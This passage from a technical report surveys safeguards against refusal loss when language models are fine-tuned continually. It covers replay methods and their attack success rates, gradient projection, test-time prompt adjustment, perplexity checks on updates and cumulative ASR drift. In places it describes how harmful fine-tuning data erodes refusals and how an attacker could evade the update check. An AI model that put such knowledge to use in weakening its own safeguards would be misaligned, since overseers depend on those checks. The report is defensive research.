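The choice of reference model matters as much as the strength of a KL penalty. In He and colleagues' formula with a penalty of strength 1, a majority answer's share can rise from 62.5% to 82% after one round and 92% after two, because each round measures the penalty from the latest model. If every round measured it from the original model, the share would stay at 82%. A fixed reference stops the drift from compounding, but the first rise still does damage if the majority answer is harmful.

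The penalty also applies only to the prompts used in training. If these are all billing questions, the assistant's refusals can change even while its predictions on those questions stay the same.

### Replaying safety examples

The most direct way to preserve a model's refusals is to keep training it to refuse. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) treat the loss of safety as catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose an earlier skill while learning a new one. They used six methods from continual learning, the field that studies this problem. Their adaptation was supervised, with a correct answer for every example, so their results don't show how well these safeguards work when updates use unlabelled data.

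The researchers first safety-trained Llama-2-7B on 5,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals and 5,000 harmless prompts that looked harmful. They then fine-tuned it on school maths, film-review sentiment or Python code. The replay methods could use a store of safety examples equal to 5% of the new data, which meant 250 examples for maths. The table shows the attack success rate after harmless fine-tuning, averaged over three sets of harmful requests.

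| Method | How it protects safety | ASR: maths | ASR: sentiment | ASR: code | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | No protection | 66.0% | 6.2% | 46.4% | 24.8% |
| EWC | Penalises changes to weights that matter for safety | 44.8% | 1.6% | 8.7% | 23.8% |
| LwF | Keeps internal activations on the new data close to the original's | 2.7% | 2.1% | 4.3% | 20.4% |
| MagMax | Merges the safety-training and task-training changes afterwards | 16.0% | 2.2% | 9.3% | 22.8% |
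| A-GEM | Removes the part of an update that conflicts with stored safety examples | 0.9% | 1.6% | 0.4% | 22.6% |
| DER | Matches the original model's token scores on stored safety examples | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 22.0% |
| Refresh | Replays stored safety examples, with a brief unlearning step | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 22.0% |

A-GEM works on the gradients. If $g$ is the gradient for the new task and $g_{\text{safe}}$ the gradient for the stored safety examples, a negative dot product means that the planned update would make the safety examples worse. A-GEM then replaces $g$ with

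$$g-\frac{g^\top g_{\text{safe}}}{\|g_{\text{safe}}\|^2}\,g_{\text{safe}}.$$

The new gradient is at right angles to $g_{\text{safe}}$, so a small enough step leaves the loss on the safety examples unchanged. Larger steps can still increase it.

The three methods with stored examples did best. LwF came fairly close without using any safety prompts during fine-tuning, so keeping a model's behaviour steady on ordinary inputs can protect refusals indirectly. The KL penalty is based on the same idea, so it may also help.

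The safeguards may look more effective here than they would in a commercial model, because this model lost so much of its safety behaviour without them. Qi, Panda and colleagues found that training on school maths raised the ASR of Meta's safety-trained version of the same model to only 3.3%, compared with 66% here. Refusals learned from 10,000 examples, as in this model, are probably easier to lose than those in Meta's version.

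Alssum and colleagues also mixed harmful requests with compliant answers into the new data. An assistant that answers account thieves and then trains on its own answers would face something similar. With 10% harmful examples, ordinary fine-tuning ended at an ASR of 77% to 87%, depending on the task, and A-GEM at 7% to 17%. DER stayed below 6%. When the harmful share in the maths data doubled to 20%, LwF's ASR jumped from 2.7% to 55.6%, while DER's was 3.5%. (On two of the three tasks, the paper prints identical LwF results for harmless data and for the 10% mixture, so one set may be a copying error.)

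Replay made the model refuse more harmless requests. After training on the 10% mixtures, DER refused 8.9% to 16.1% of harmless prompts that looked harmful, compared with 1.4% to 3.0% for LwF and about 1% for ordinary fine-tuning. A company that tracked only ASR would choose DER without noticing the extra refusals.

Most unsupervised methods could include replay as an extra term in the loss. DER's target scores come from the original model, so nobody has to write them, and they stay fixed through later updates. People still have to collect harmful requests and check that the original model refuses them. For the support assistant, the store would need Swahili requests as well as English ones, since refusal examples in ordinary text hardly helped Li and colleagues' model with a new form of input. The store may not need to be large. On the 10% maths mixture, DER's ASR was 2.3% with 250 stored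 examples and 3.5% with 50.

### Filters and smaller updates

Two simpler safeguards look weaker. Filtering keeps only the pseudo-labels that seem reliable, usually the confident ones. This fails once a model has become confident in wrong answers, which would explain ETA's accuracy of 1.1% on the long stream. Simple rules can also fail. In majority-vote training, a rule that accepted only numeric answers let through deliberately composed inputs. The company could instead remove harmful requests from the stream before training. That would stop the assistant from learning its own harmful answers, but it wouldn't prevent the kind of loss Khattar and colleagues saw after adding 50 harmless prompts.

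The other approach is to change fewer weights. Tent changes fewer than 1% of a model's parameters but still collapsed. Every run in *Unforgotten Safety* used LoRA to train only a small set of added weights, including the run that reached an attack success rate of 66%. Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues had more success when they froze the half of the weights that mattered most to the original model's abilities. So which weights change probably matters more than how many. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* cites a possible reason, which is that safety depends on a few directions in weight space that continued training easily disturbs. Even a small update can move the model along those directions.

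### Adjusting the prompt

The method in *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) changes the prompt's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token when it enters the model, and leaves the model's weights unchanged. It adds small random changes to the embeddings, generates a reply for each version, and sends the replies to OpenAI's moderation service, which scores them for 13 kinds of harm. It then moves the embeddings in the direction that lowered the worst score. It repeats these steps until that score falls below 0.1, up to a maximum of ten rounds. The changes are so small that the embeddings still correspond to the original words.

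Saglam and Kalogerias tested five models with 1 to 20 billion parameters on 2,000 jailbreak prompts and 400 direct harmful requests. They report that the method removed nearly every reply that the service had flagged. But the same service guided the method and judged the result, so a harmful reply that the service fails to flag counts as a success. The replies were also only 128 tokens long.

Because the method starts over with each prompt, its own errors can't build up from one request to the next. An operator could in principle add it to a model that has drifted. The model would have to generate several extra replies per request, and the method would work in Swahili only as well as the moderation service does.

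### Checking an update before release

Safeguards can fail without any obvious sign, so the company also needs to inspect each new version. Antonelli and colleagues propose a quick check based on perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a model. The provider keeps a private set of harmful questions $q_i$, each with the opening of a harmful answer $t_i$. For old weights $\theta$ and new weights $\theta'$, it computes

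$$D_i=\text{PPL}_{\theta}(t_i\mid q_i)-\text{PPL}_{\theta'}(t_i\mid q_i).$$

A positive value means the update made the harmful opening more likely. The provider divides the average of these differences by their standard deviation and flags the update if the result exceeds a threshold, which was between 0.56 and 0.91 for the four models tested. The provider can run this check without access to the customer's data.

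The detection method was tested on updates of five training steps, with about 50 harmful and 50 harmless updates per model. It caught every harmful update and raised at most one false alarm per model. An attacker who knew or guessed the private questions could probably evade it. The test counted any alarm about an update on harmless data as false, although training on harmless data can also weaken refusals.

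Gradual adaptation to a new language would be harder to judge. As the assistant learns Swahili, all Swahili text becomes more probable, including harmful answers, so the check could flag an update that has done no damage. It would help to compare the rise in probability for harmful Swahili answers with the rise for harmless ones. Antonelli and colleagues already track a separate set of harmless maths questions, but their rule for flagging an update uses only the harmful set.

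A perplexity check cannot replace reading what the model writes. After every update, the company should rerun its refusal, over-refusal and honesty tests in both languages and check that the replies make sense. When Antonelli and colleagues gave a standard Llama3 70B judge 50 garbled replies from over-trained models, it labelled all 50 as harmful. Adding a check for valid replies removed the error.

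### Small losses that add up

Whether an update passes these tests depends on which earlier version the company compares it with. Suppose the original assistant has an ASR of 2%, and each weekly update adds half a percentage point. A rule that rejects any update raising ASR by more than one point over the previous version would accept every update. The same limit measured against the original would reject the third update, when ASR reaches 3.5%.

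| Update | ASR | Rise over the previous version | First rule | Rise over the original | Second rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 0.5 | Pass | 0.5 | Pass |
| 2 | 3.0% | 0.5 | Pass | 1.0 | Pass |
| 3 | 3.5% | 0.5 | Pass | 1.5 | Fail |
| 10 | 7.0% | 0.5 | Pass | 5.0 | Fail |
| 20 | 12.0% | 0.5 | Pass | 10.0 | Fail |

Under the first rule, the attack success rate rises to six times its original level in 20 weeks without a failed test. The second rule stops the process at the third update.

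Real measurements are noisier than this. If each test uses a fresh sample of 300 harmful prompts, the standard error of the difference between 2% and 3.5% is about 1.3 points, so the second rule could easily fail to flag the third update. By the tenth, the rise of 5 points is about three standard errors and hard to miss. Waiting doesn't help with the first rule, because the difference it measures stays at half a point. The company would need about 7,000 prompts per test to make that difference two standard errors.

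Using the same prompts each time reduces noise and allows a more sensitive measure. Sójka and colleagues count negative flips, the cases the original model got right and the adapted one gets wrong. For refusals, a negative flip is a harmful request that the original assistant refused and the adapted one answers. If an update fixes five old failures and introduces five new ones, the ASR stays the same but the flip count is five. In their image experiments, CoTTA's negative flips kept rising with each repeat, even on streams where its accuracy remained far above the unadapted model's.

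The original version also matters when a test fails. Rolling back from the tenth update to the ninth would still leave the assistant with an ASR of 6.5%, so the company has to keep the original weights, or at least a recent version that passed a comparison with the original.
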